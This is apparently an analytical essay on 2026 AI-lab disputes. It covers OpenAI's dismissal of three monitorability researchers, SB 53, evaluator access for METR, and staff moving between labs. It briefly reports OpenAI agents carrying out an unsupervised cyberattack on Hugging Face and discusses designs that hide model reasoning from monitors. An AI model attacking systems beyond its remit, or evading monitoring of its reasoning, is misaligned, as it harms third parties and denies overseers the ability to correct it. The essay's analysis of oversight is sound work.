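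The timing of her dismissal is weak evidence of retaliation. Someone who runs product policy regularly objects to product plans, so almost any dismissal from that job would come soon after an objection. California's SB 53 had taken effect days earlier but probably would not have protected her, because it covers mass-casualty events and her objection concerned erotic chats. The state's general whistleblower statute might have protected her if she had reasonably believed, and told a manager, that the plan would break child protection law.

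### Monitorability and METR

The dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in the autumn of 2026 are much better documented. All three had worked on monitorability, the extent to which people can follow what an AI model is doing by reading its written reasoning. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in late 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, which improved their results in mathematics and programming and let staff check the text for signs that a model was planning something it shouldn't.

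The companies had adopted written reasoning because it improved models' performance, and they could drop it if another design worked better. In a 2025 paper they led before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak argued that developers should preserve this way of seeing how a model makes decisions. Their co-authors included Wang and leading figures at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

By the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps. The fullest account of what happened next is a Wall Street Journal article from later in October, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid this change. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose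 two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

Meanwhile METR was investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he argued internally that METR would get too little access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and made Korbak its main technical contact with METR. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help interpret the records, and Korbak exchanged messages with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted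 messaging app.

### The leak inquiry and the dismissals

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", but also worried publicly about a race among companies to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks OpenAI told its staff that it was investigating a leak.

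Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the Signal chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages, a setting that deletes each message after a chosen time. A week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

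The dismissals became public on 1 October. OpenAI has said only that they took place that week. That day, Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quoted a campaigner who contrasted the dismissals with Sam Altman's recent support for slowing AI development.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and its safety committees. They denied that they were The Information's source or had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to go ahead with embedding outside safety auditors, keep its models monitorable, and let its safety researchers talk openly with outside experts. Financial Express reported that they also argued that the Hugging Face inquiry was unprecedented and that the company had made up its procedures as it went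 along. Korbak wrote separately that he believed his warnings about monitorability were the real reason for his dismissal.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had described in their letter. They denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said OpenAI would remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. They agreed with the letter that preserving monitorability required a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. The company told KJZZ that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

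OpenAI's agreement with the recommendations is weak evidence of its motives, because a company can share an employee's aims and still punish her for pursuing them in an inconvenient way. The table sorts the main claims by whether the two sides agree on them. "Unexplained" marks points OpenAI has not publicly answered.

| Claim | Status | What each side has said |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak's job included talking to METR | Agreed | OpenAI put him on the team, and the dispute is about how he communicated |
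| Some of the researchers used disappearing messages with Greenblatt | Agreed | Korbak calls this basic security practice. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal, and that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals |
| The researchers gave company secrets to outsiders | Disputed | All three deny it. OpenAI alleges mishandling but has not publicly identified a secret |
| Greenblatt passed secrets to The Information | Disputed | OpenAI's investigators suspected him, according to Balesni. Greenblatt denies it |
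| Balesni had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt | Unexplained | Balesni says he did. OpenAI did not address this in its statement |
| Wang opened a sensitive email addressed to an executive | Agreed | She says it was a mistake, that she reported it at once, and that she had earlier asked the company to remove her access |
| Why OpenAI dismissed Wang | Unexplained | She says managers cited repeated access to the executive's email. A spokeswoman later said the access itself was not a problem |
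| The further breach of trust | Unexplained | OpenAI has not described it |
| The dismissals were punishment for raising concerns | Disputed | The researchers say they were, and OpenAI says they were not |

### The case for secrecy

A model's design can be even harder to protect than its weights. Security staff can watch for the large transfer needed to steal the weights, but a design idea may be short enough for an employee to remember. A rival that hears it can skip months of failed experiments, and the company that paid for those experiments cannot make the idea secret again.

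Sharing a design even with an honest evaluator is risky, because it adds another person whom a spy can hack or recruit. Anthropic, which was presenting itself that month as unusually open, also tells its staff not to discuss model architectures with METR because the risk of leaks is high. OpenAI's caution about sharing designs is therefore not unusual.

There is also a safety argument for secrecy. If Astra does use a technique that makes models more capable and harder to read, publishing the details would help competitors copy it, so someone who shares Balesni's fear of such designs could reasonably want the method kept secret. But that doesn't justify hiding from the public that a lab is moving towards less readable models.

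Disappearing messages make these problems worse. If a company suspects someone of leaking and its employees' messages with him have disappeared, it cannot establish what they told him, even if they are innocent. OpenAI also had reason to expect lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack, and American companies must generally preserve relevant records once they expect to be sued. In 2023 a federal judge criticised Google for letting employees' chats auto-delete during a lawsuit. The setting does protect against someone who steals or hacks a phone, as Korbak says, but it also removes the employer's only way to check a conversation held outside its own systems.

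AI companies face a real threat from insiders. On 13 October federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recording device in an executive conference room. Prosecutors say he hid the device in toilet paper and used an AI tool meant for staff to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and work out who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. The charges were unproven when they became public. In January a San Francisco jury had convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China.

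According to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*, OpenAI has also accused an employee, who returned to Apple after six months, of sending more than 100 confidential hardware files to personal accounts. Apple responded that its own investigation had found no confidential OpenAI information.

None of these cases involved a safety researcher talking to an evaluator. Still, a security rule that exempted people with good motives would be useless, because a spy would claim to have them. Alfozan's arrest shows what OpenAI had to guard against, but it came after the three dismissals, so it cannot by itself explain why the company acted when it did.

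### Years of warnings about lax security

OpenAI's claim to have enforced clear rules is harder to accept given what other employees say about its security. In a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, the five people who described years of internal warnings also said that most of the company's code sat in a single repository. Anyone with access to it could read the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work, and much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack. Three of the five said OpenAI did not regularly check internal tools for weaknesses, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models.

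OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. It said its main repository does not contain its model weights and that it now reviews its tools regularly. But in July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to help them break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and they reached the main repository. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

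If many people could read about the company's designs, many people could have told The Information about Astra. Finding that three employees had been in contact with Greenblatt did not identify the source. OpenAI had reason to tighten its security despite past laxity, and it had begun to do so in August. A company that tightens its rules late will probably punish conduct it used to overlook. This would fit the researchers' claim that they had acted within the working norms of the time. It would also fit OpenAI's claim that they broke its policies, if it had written those policies but not enforced them.

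### Retaliation or ordinary enforcement

The best test of whether OpenAI retaliated against the three would be to compare them with other employees. If colleagues who had never criticised the company also used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, that would be strong evidence of retaliation. The company's explanation would be much more plausible if it had dismissed such colleagues too. Korbak says the practice is common across Silicon Valley, so there should be plenty of cases to compare. OpenAI's investigators also interviewed other staff, but what those people had done and what happened to them is not publicly known.

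Internal messages could also provide evidence of a motive, for example if a manager had complained about Balesni's proposal, or about Korbak's demands for METR, shortly before the decision. OpenAI could defend its decision by pointing to a written rule from before the summer that prohibited Signal for this kind of work, or to a particular message that contained a secret. A lie to the investigators would also justify a dismissal, whatever the employee's views. OpenAI has published nothing of this kind.

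OpenAI has some excuse for not describing the violations publicly. It cannot publish a secret to prove that somebody shared it, and a detailed accusation could lead to a defamation claim. But it could still have written privately to the three, who say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. It could also have let a retired judge or another independent person examine the file and publish a conclusion. If the violations were as clear as OpenAI says, its refusal to describe them even to the three is hard to understand.

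Some public facts count against retaliation. The inquiry followed a press report about a closely guarded technique. OpenAI had tolerated Korbak's public criticism, and it endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July staff letter whose central term Wang had coined. Balesni wrote his proposal with colleagues, and nobody has reported that OpenAI dismissed them.

Other facts point towards retaliation. All three wanted outsiders to see more or wanted limits on new designs, and Korbak had argued for METR to have more access while a vice-president was trying to restrict it. Wang was the only one of the three whose stated offence did not involve an evaluator, and OpenAI's explanation for that dismissal also seems to have changed. Courts often treat a changing explanation as a sign that the original one was a pretext.

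OpenAI's account of why it dismissed Korbak and Balesni overlaps with theirs more than the two sides' language suggests. Both men say managers told them the problem was how they had dealt with outside safety organisations. OpenAI can call those dealings mishandling information, while the men call them their job. OpenAI may have dismissed them because it suspected a leak through Greenblatt, couldn't prove one, and no longer trusted people whose messages to him had vanished. If so, it could truthfully deny punishing them for their opinions, and they could truthfully say they lost their jobs for working with METR. This explanation probably fits the public evidence best, but it doesn't account for Wang's case.

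### How SB 53 would apply

Korbak and Balesni helped investigate one of the most serious losses of control so far, so they have a good claim to be among the risk staff whom California's SB 53 covers. Wang's claim is less certain because little is publicly known about her duties.

It is less clear whether the law protects what they reported. Balesni could argue that a design that hides a model's reasoning makes the model more likely to escape human control, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that agents could carry out a cyberattack unsupervised. OpenAI could reply that a possible future design is not the specific and substantial danger that the law requires. The law would also have protected reporting a violation of the transparency rules, but none of the three has publicly claimed to have done so.

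Under SB 53, Balesni's discussions with a senior executive could count as a protected report. The law does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so it would not protect either man if OpenAI dismissed them solely over Balesni's exchanges with Greenblatt and Korbak's with METR.

If either man could show that a protected report had probably contributed to his dismissal, the burden of proof would pass to OpenAI, which would then have to produce what it has so far kept private, such as the rule on messaging apps and how it treated others who broke it. Wang has the best evidence of a pretext but perhaps the weakest claim under SB 53, because her best-known concern, that AI development was moving too fast, is an opinion about the whole industry rather than a report of a particular danger at OpenAI.

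The request to unlock personal phones was probably lawful. California generally forbids employers to demand access to employees' personal messages, except for those the employer reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. The company's policy on raising concerns would also be of limited use to the researchers, because OpenAI promises protection from retaliation for raising concerns in good faith but treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct.

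### What evaluators may see

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to keep METR out. Altman had promised on 12 September to match Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Both companies announced arrangements in October, which the Journal described in the account reprinted by Hindustan Times.

Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", including office space, hardware and internal tools. It told its own employees to share information with them, except in certain categories such as model architectures. OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. OpenAI also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, so it had not abandoned outside assessment as of late October.

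Of the two known restrictions, Anthropic's rule limits what METR can learn, while OpenAI's redactions limited what METR could tell others. The redactions meant the public could not be sure it had seen METR's full findings. OpenAI may well restrict what evaluators see too, since Glaese had pressed for this during the Hugging Face inquiry.

Excluding architectures matters a great deal for monitorability. An evaluator can test a finished model without knowing how it works inside, for example by giving it a task on which it could cheat and checking whether its written reasoning reveals that it did. But she can't learn that the company is planning a design with far less written reasoning, so she can't object while the plan is still easy to change. An Anthropic employee who told METR about such a plan would probably be breaking the rule.

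Anthropic's rule at least makes clear which subjects employees should avoid. Korbak has called for companies to set clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. If OpenAI's new contracts also specify which messaging apps people may use and who can authorise a disclosure, a future case like his will be much easier to judge.

### Whether staff became more afraid

Most of the evidence for a chilling effect comes from the people OpenAI dismissed. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were "afraid to talk to third parties now" and afraid of raising safety concerns. Wang wrote that people inside the company were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three. The dismissed employees were well placed to hear from worried colleagues, but they also had an interest in showing that the dismissals had done damage. OpenAI responded that many of its researchers work productively with outside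 safety organisations. METR declined to comment to KJZZ on the dismissals.

No survey compares how OpenAI's staff felt before and after the dismissals. METR and Redwood could provide better evidence by publishing how often employees contacted them in each period, if the numbers were large enough that no individual could be identified. In November more than two dozen sources still spoke anonymously to Axios about their worries over unreleased models, so the dismissals had not silenced everyone at the leading labs. But if staff now think that talking even to an approved evaluator can get them fired, some of them may prefer a journalist who will protect their names. That would also be bad for OpenAI, because a journalist has much less reason than METR to keep its secrets.

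### Congress and the courts

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Altman on 29 October. Constantin (2026) reported in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* that they called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked Altman to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. The letter contained eleven sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November.

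The Democrats also wrote, citing the New York Times, that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, staff raised the concern internally and executives overruled them for commercial reasons. OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Rep. Greg Casar on 31 August. His office had already complained in September about OpenAI's "unwillingness" to provide information.

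OpenAI is not known to have published a reply to the October letter, and the signatories, who belonged to the minority party, could not compel one. According to Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026), on 3 January 2027 the Democrats' new majorities gain the power to subpoena documents and witnesses. A committee could then demand the leak investigation's file if it decided the three dismissals were worth its time.

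California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports. He alleges that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law. OpenAI answered that he was singling it out for a problem that every major lab had found. Although the case does not concern the dismissals, Bonta blames an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety, so his lawyers may well ask for records of what staff told executives and how executives responded. He also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

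No lawsuit by Korbak, Balesni or Wang had been reported by the start of December. They still have time, because California usually allows three years to bring a claim under its general whistleblower statute. If their contracts require private arbitration, they could bring a claim and settle it without the public learning what OpenAI found on their phones.

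## Whether staff moving between labs makes them safer

Researchers who think their lab is careless can often find work at another one, and several people who worried about safety at OpenAI have gone to Anthropic. The lab that hires a careful researcher gains her judgement, but the lab she left goes on training models without her objections.

### How movement could help

Few people know how to train the largest models, so a lab may struggle to replace one who leaves. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that pay packages for the most sought-after researchers reached hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. An executive who might lose such a researcher to a rival has a strong reason to listen to her, even if she never leaves. In Hirschman's terms, the possibility of exit makes voice more effective. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise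 safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

A reputation for caution can also help a lab recruit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unwilling to match the salaries Meta offered in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, yet the company kept most of its staff. If researchers will turn down money to work somewhere careful, the savings on salaries offset some of the cost of caution, and other labs have a commercial reason to copy it. But recruits have to judge a lab from outside, so a company could relax its standards long before its reputation suffered.

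People who move between labs take their methods with them. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Jan Leike, published a way to train an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Leike later moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, and both OpenAI and Anthropic trained their chatbots with later versions of the technique. It began as safety research, but it also made chatbots helpful enough to sell, so spreading it probably sped up the race too. Labs publish much of their safety research, so a rival can often adopt a method without hiring anyone. A new employee is most useful for knowing what the papers leave out, such as which tests turned out to be misleading.

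Someone who has worked at two labs can also compare them, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic. Confidentiality agreements cover the details of a former employer's work, but people are still fairly free to tell new colleagues whether that lab is as reckless as those colleagues imagine.

### How movement could do harm

When cautious people gather at one lab, the others lose their internal critics. In one week of 2024, OpenAI lost both leaders of its superalignment team, who were the people best placed to press for the computing power the company had promised the team.

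Departures also create new competitors. The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI and built one of its strongest rivals. Ilya Sutskever later started Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that Murati's company raised about $2 billion in July 2025, the largest seed round in Silicon Valley's history. By January 2026 it had released one product, a tool for adapting existing models, so a new lab does not always add much competition.

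If most people move for money, executives will mainly respond to threats to leave by raising pay. A rival's large offer gives them no reason to test their models more carefully. Very high pay also gives researchers more to lose by challenging their employer, at least until their equity vests.

### Fifteen departures from a lab of 100

Suppose Lab A employs 100 people, 30 of whom would object if managers skipped a safety test. If 15 of them leave, 15 objectors remain among 85 employees, and their share falls from 30% to about 18%. If Lab A then replaces the leavers with people who would not object, the share drops to 15%.

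All 15 go to Lab B, which also had 100 employees and 30 objectors. It now has 45 objectors among 115 people, or 39%. The two labs together still employ 60 objectors, so any overall benefit has to come from what the 15 can do at Lab B that they couldn't do at Lab A. If executives at both labs give way whenever a fifth of the staff object, for example, the move is a pure loss, because Lab A has fallen below that level and Lab B was already above it.

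Lab B's safety gain also has to be large to offset Lab A's loss, because either lab could cause a disaster by itself. Suppose the chance of a serious accident in a given year is 4% at Lab A and 3% at Lab B, and losing half its objectors raises Lab A's chance to 6%. Lab B would then have to cut its own risk to about 0.9% to keep the chance of at least one accident the same. A cut that large would be hard for fifteen people to achieve at a lab that was already careful.

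The figures change if Lab B can influence Lab A. Suppose the 15 develop a safeguard that Lab A adopts, or help pass a law that binds both companies, and Lab A's risk falls from 6% to 5%. Lab B's risk then has to fall only to about 2%. These percentages are invented, but they show why the case for joining the most careful lab depends so heavily on that lab's influence over the others.

A cautious researcher could join the lab that has the fewest people like her. VKTR reports that the safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro made such a move in early 2026, leaving Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, in charge of its work on catastrophic risks. One person, even in a senior post, can't replace the many who left OpenAI for Anthropic. But if a lab has lost half its objectors to a rival, an extra one is probably worth more there than at the rival.

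### What the staff-flow figures measure

The best-known figures come from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which used a database tracking more than 650 million professionals and 80 million organisations, and named Anthropic the leader in keeping staff. OODA Loop gives SignalFire's hiring ratios from the summer of 2025. A second set of figures comes from Zeki, which studies the movement of AI researchers and advanced engineers. Fortune (2026) reported Zeki's findings in August.

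| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hired from 2021 to early 2023 who were still there two years later | 80% | 67% | 78% (DeepMind) | 64% | SignalFire, cited by TechRepublic |
| Engineers hired for each one lost, 2025 | 2.68 | 2.18 | 1.17 (whole company) | 2.07 | SignalFire, cited by OODA Loop |
| Researchers and advanced engineers hired for each one lost | 22 (2025) | 5.7 (2025) | About 2 (DeepMind, 2026) | 3 (2025) | Zeki, cited by Fortune |

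Anthropic comes first on every measure, but its two-point lead over DeepMind in retention is less impressive than it looks because the company was tiny in those years. If it hired 150 people in the period, the lead amounts to three employees. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) warns that small headcounts and short histories make retention at Anthropic and OpenAI difficult to assess. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (August 2025) looked at engineers across the technology industry and named Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon as the leaders in keeping them.

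The ratios of hires to departures mostly measure growth. A young lab with 500 researchers might hire 1,100 and lose 50 in a year, while an older one with 5,000 hires 1,000 and loses 500. The first has a ratio of 22 to 1 and the second 2 to 1, yet each has lost a tenth of its original staff. But DeepMind's own ratio fell from about 12 hires per departure to 2, which a difference in size between labs can't explain.

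SignalFire also counted moves between particular labs. Fortune (2025) reports that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. SignalFire expected some of this, since Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team. If the ratios aren't adjusted for lab size, they also exaggerate Anthropic's appeal. When one lab has five times as many engineers as another, and every engineer is equally likely to switch, five people will join the smaller lab for each one who joins the larger.

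Anthropic remained the most popular destination a year later. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's report, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers suggest that DeepMind may have become less attractive because it tightened its rules on publishing research. This explanation is plausible, but the fact that the two changes happened at about the same time doesn't prove that one caused the other. Miles Brundage gave limits on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving OpenAI. A lab that restricts what its researchers can say may therefore lose some of them to labs with looser rules.

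### Why people moved

None of these figures include a reason for leaving. SignalFire and Zeki counted where people worked, and nobody has published the share of moves that had anything to do with safety.

Leike's move to Anthropic in May 2024 is the clearest case. He had publicly criticised OpenAI's priorities, and he said he was joining Anthropic to continue his old team's work. John Schulman's move that August was less of a protest. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*, alignment research partly drew him to Anthropic, but he also wanted to return to hands-on technical work and was confident that OpenAI would thrive without him. He stayed at Anthropic for about six months before joining Thinking Machines.

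The next year's moves had much more to do with money. In the summer of 2025 Meta began recruiting for a new superintelligence group, and Mark Zuckerberg often made the offers himself. OpenAI responded with retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and larger stock awards than its competitors gave, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

Pay did not fully determine where AI researchers worked. Tom's Hardware's *Despite $2M salaries, Meta can't keep AI staff* cites one online post about roughly three people who had turned down more than $2 million a year from Meta within a week, and SignalFire credited Anthropic's success to its culture and the freedom it gave researchers. But a researcher who chose Anthropic in 2025 was not necessarily giving up money, because its equity was rising so quickly that a lower salary there could easily have been the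 better offer.

In January 2026 three members of Thinking Machines' founding team, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI. Another researcher, Lia Guy, was reportedly going there too. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with staff at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that the departures were mostly about money, and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". Kahn and Goldman suggest it probably also mattered that OpenAI could offer more computing power, its equity seemed less risky, and a stock-market listing looked closer. Some staff had also been frustrated by the start-up's unclear product plans. None of these explanations involves safety, and the three founders were to report to the head of OpenAI's product business, not to its head of research.

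Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes more moves that summer. Lilian Weng, who had led safety work at OpenAI, left Thinking Machines because she wanted a more focused job. Days later The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better ones. Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, left Google for Anthropic.

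By a rough count, four of the thirteen people in the prominent cases either gave a reason connected with safety or moved into a safety job: Leike, Schulman, Coxon and Scandinaro. As far as is publicly known, Zoph, Metz, Schoenholz, Guy, Weng, Shazeer and Jumper did neither, nor did Andrew Tulloch and Daniel Gross, who left new labs for Meta. The true share across the industry is probably much lower, because reporters are more likely to cover someone who leaves over safety than one who leaves for a better salary.

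### What makes it easier or harder to change labs

California has refused to enforce most non-compete clauses since 1872, so a researcher can resign from OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday. Since 2024 the state has also barred employers from trying to enforce such clauses when staff signed them outside California. Researchers in California can therefore credibly threaten to join a rival.

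The same threat is weaker in Britain, where courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind barred some of its British staff from joining competitors for six months, and some senior researchers for a year, while continuing to pay them. Google said it used the clauses selectively to protect its legitimate interests. After a year away, a researcher's knowledge may be badly out of date, and a rival may prefer to hire someone else. But the clauses may also help safety by slowing the spread of methods for making models more powerful and making it harder for people who leave to start another competitor.

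A trade-secret lawsuit can have a similar effect even in California. In August 2025 xAI sued an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied its confidential files, and a federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. The law is not supposed to stop people from using their general skills, so a researcher who takes no files has much less to fear, though she may still worry about the cost of defending herself. She also has to be careful about what she tells her new employer, because an unpublished safety test, like a training method, can be a trade secret.

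Vesting schedules affect when people can afford to leave. Suppose a lab grants a new researcher $4 million of equity over four years, with nothing vesting until she has worked there for twelve months. If she resigns in protest after five months, she gets none of it. If the equity vests monthly from the start, she keeps about $417,000. OpenAI sped up vesting for new employees to recruit them, but this also reduced the money they would lose by leaving on principle. Retention bonuses have the opposite effect if staff have to stay to collect them.

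Selling shares also makes it easier for employees to leave, because they depend less on the company's goodwill once they have cash instead of equity. Companies often bar employees from selling for up to six months after a stock-market listing. If Anthropic did so when it listed in November 2026, many of its staff will find it much easier to leave by mid-2027, whatever their reasons.

### Researchers and company policy

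Curi's evidence that researchers have changed their companies' behaviour comes mostly from OpenAI. Greg Brockman, its president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some of the researchers had openly criticised it. This is a fairly good example because the staff objected to that particular group before the donation was cancelled. But the money appears to have been Brockman's own, and cancelling the gift didn't change how OpenAI trains or tests its models.

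Researchers and other employees also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state legislators. The company supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. A source close to the Trump administration credited the researchers with even more influence, complaining that they had "neutered" the company. The source disliked the change and so had no wish to flatter the staff, but may have blamed them to explain why OpenAI had become a less reliable ally. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner.

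OpenAI gave a different explanation. A spokesperson said the company welcomed internal debate, but its positions depended on what it saw in its own technology and how quickly capabilities were advancing. Other people close to the labs told Curi that executives were adapting to a political backlash and closer scrutiny of safety incidents, and that they had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it in their favour.

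These explanations are compatible, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each one mattered. Comparing labs would help. If companies whose staff spoke out less changed their positions on the same bills at about the same time, the backlash was probably the main cause. If OpenAI went further than those companies, its researchers deserve more of the credit.

Even if some researchers have this influence, not all do. Curi describes a small elite. Her article came out the day after the dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang became public, and she treats the dismissals as a sign of how much dissent OpenAI will tolerate. A company in a race most needs to keep the people who make its models more capable, so safety specialists may have less bargaining power.

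Wiblin argues that the fear of losing staff may also explain why public criticism works. A journalist's article or an outside expert's complaint can deter people from joining a company even if no regulator acts on it. Wiblin thinks this matters more as AI advances faster, because there often won't be time to wait for legislation. He also offers a simpler explanation, that many people inside the companies want to do the right thing.

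Wiblin's main example is Anthropic's draft federal bill, which he urged the company's employees to oppose. He says the revision Anthropic promised would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but not halt a dangerous model themselves. Anthropic may have made this partial concession to satisfy legislators rather than its own staff. Wiblin also complains that the company had promoted the bill privately, which made it very hard for insiders to object. Researchers can't use their scarcity to bargain over a decision they don't know about.

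### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and quit in about August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), dated 26 November and updated on 1 December, he wrote that he left partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. After leaving, he talked to hundreds of people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, and became more convinced of some of his reservations.

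Zarkesh doesn't doubt that Anthropic's staff and leaders mean well, but he argues that their good intentions lead them astray. People who believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier for them to compromise on safety when caution might let a rival overtake it. He found that Anthropic required a very strong case for any decision that risked letting it fall behind.

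He traces this through Anthropic's history. At first the company was unsure whether to do research that made models more capable. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually it considered progress towards recursive self-improvement desirable. He also cites its abandoned commitment to pause and its reversal of a plan to drop zero data retention, under which an AI company does not keep what its business customers send to its models.

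Zarkesh thinks this has made the race faster, because Anthropic advanced the frontier itself, put pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helped Chinese developers, who could train their models on the output of Anthropic's models. He is more worried about the effect on cooperation. If Anthropic is racing because nobody else can be trusted to lead, it has an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors, since any evidence that OpenAI had become more responsible would weaken Anthropic's case for moving fast.

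This also affects what a careful lab gains by attracting careful people. In the two-lab example, the fifteen newcomers objected to how Lab A was run, but they may well agree with Lab B's managers. Zarkesh writes that biases are hard to notice among intelligent, well-meaning colleagues who share them, and that he did not see the extent of his own until he left. He also points out that few people leave Anthropic. This retention, which SignalFire counted as a success, means that few staff ever compare the company's view of its rivals with what they find outside.

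Zarkesh wants the labs to start trusting one another. *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 22 November OpenAI published its base models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, and proposed a framework of shared safety metrics. Labs guard these figures closely, and Zarkesh calls their release "a true olive branch". He admits that OpenAI may favour a measure that suits its own competitive position, and that perplexity is only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do. According to ITHome, a Chinese site summarising a Business Insider report, he found Amodei dismissive for giving the disclosure a single sentence in an essay, and he hopes Amodei and Sam Altman will talk to each other more. Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to Faisal.

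The best defence of Anthropic starts with the point that OpenAI, Google and others would still be building these systems without it, and it is far from obvious that they would go slowly. A leading lab can delay a model to study its risks and still have some influence when it releases the model, while a lab a year behind does not slow the others by waiting. The founders' original argument that safety researchers need access to the most capable models still applies. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", meaning that safety advances at a leading developer eventually spread to the rest. The example depended on Lab B influencing Lab A in this way. Zarkesh replies that it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people you hoped to influence.

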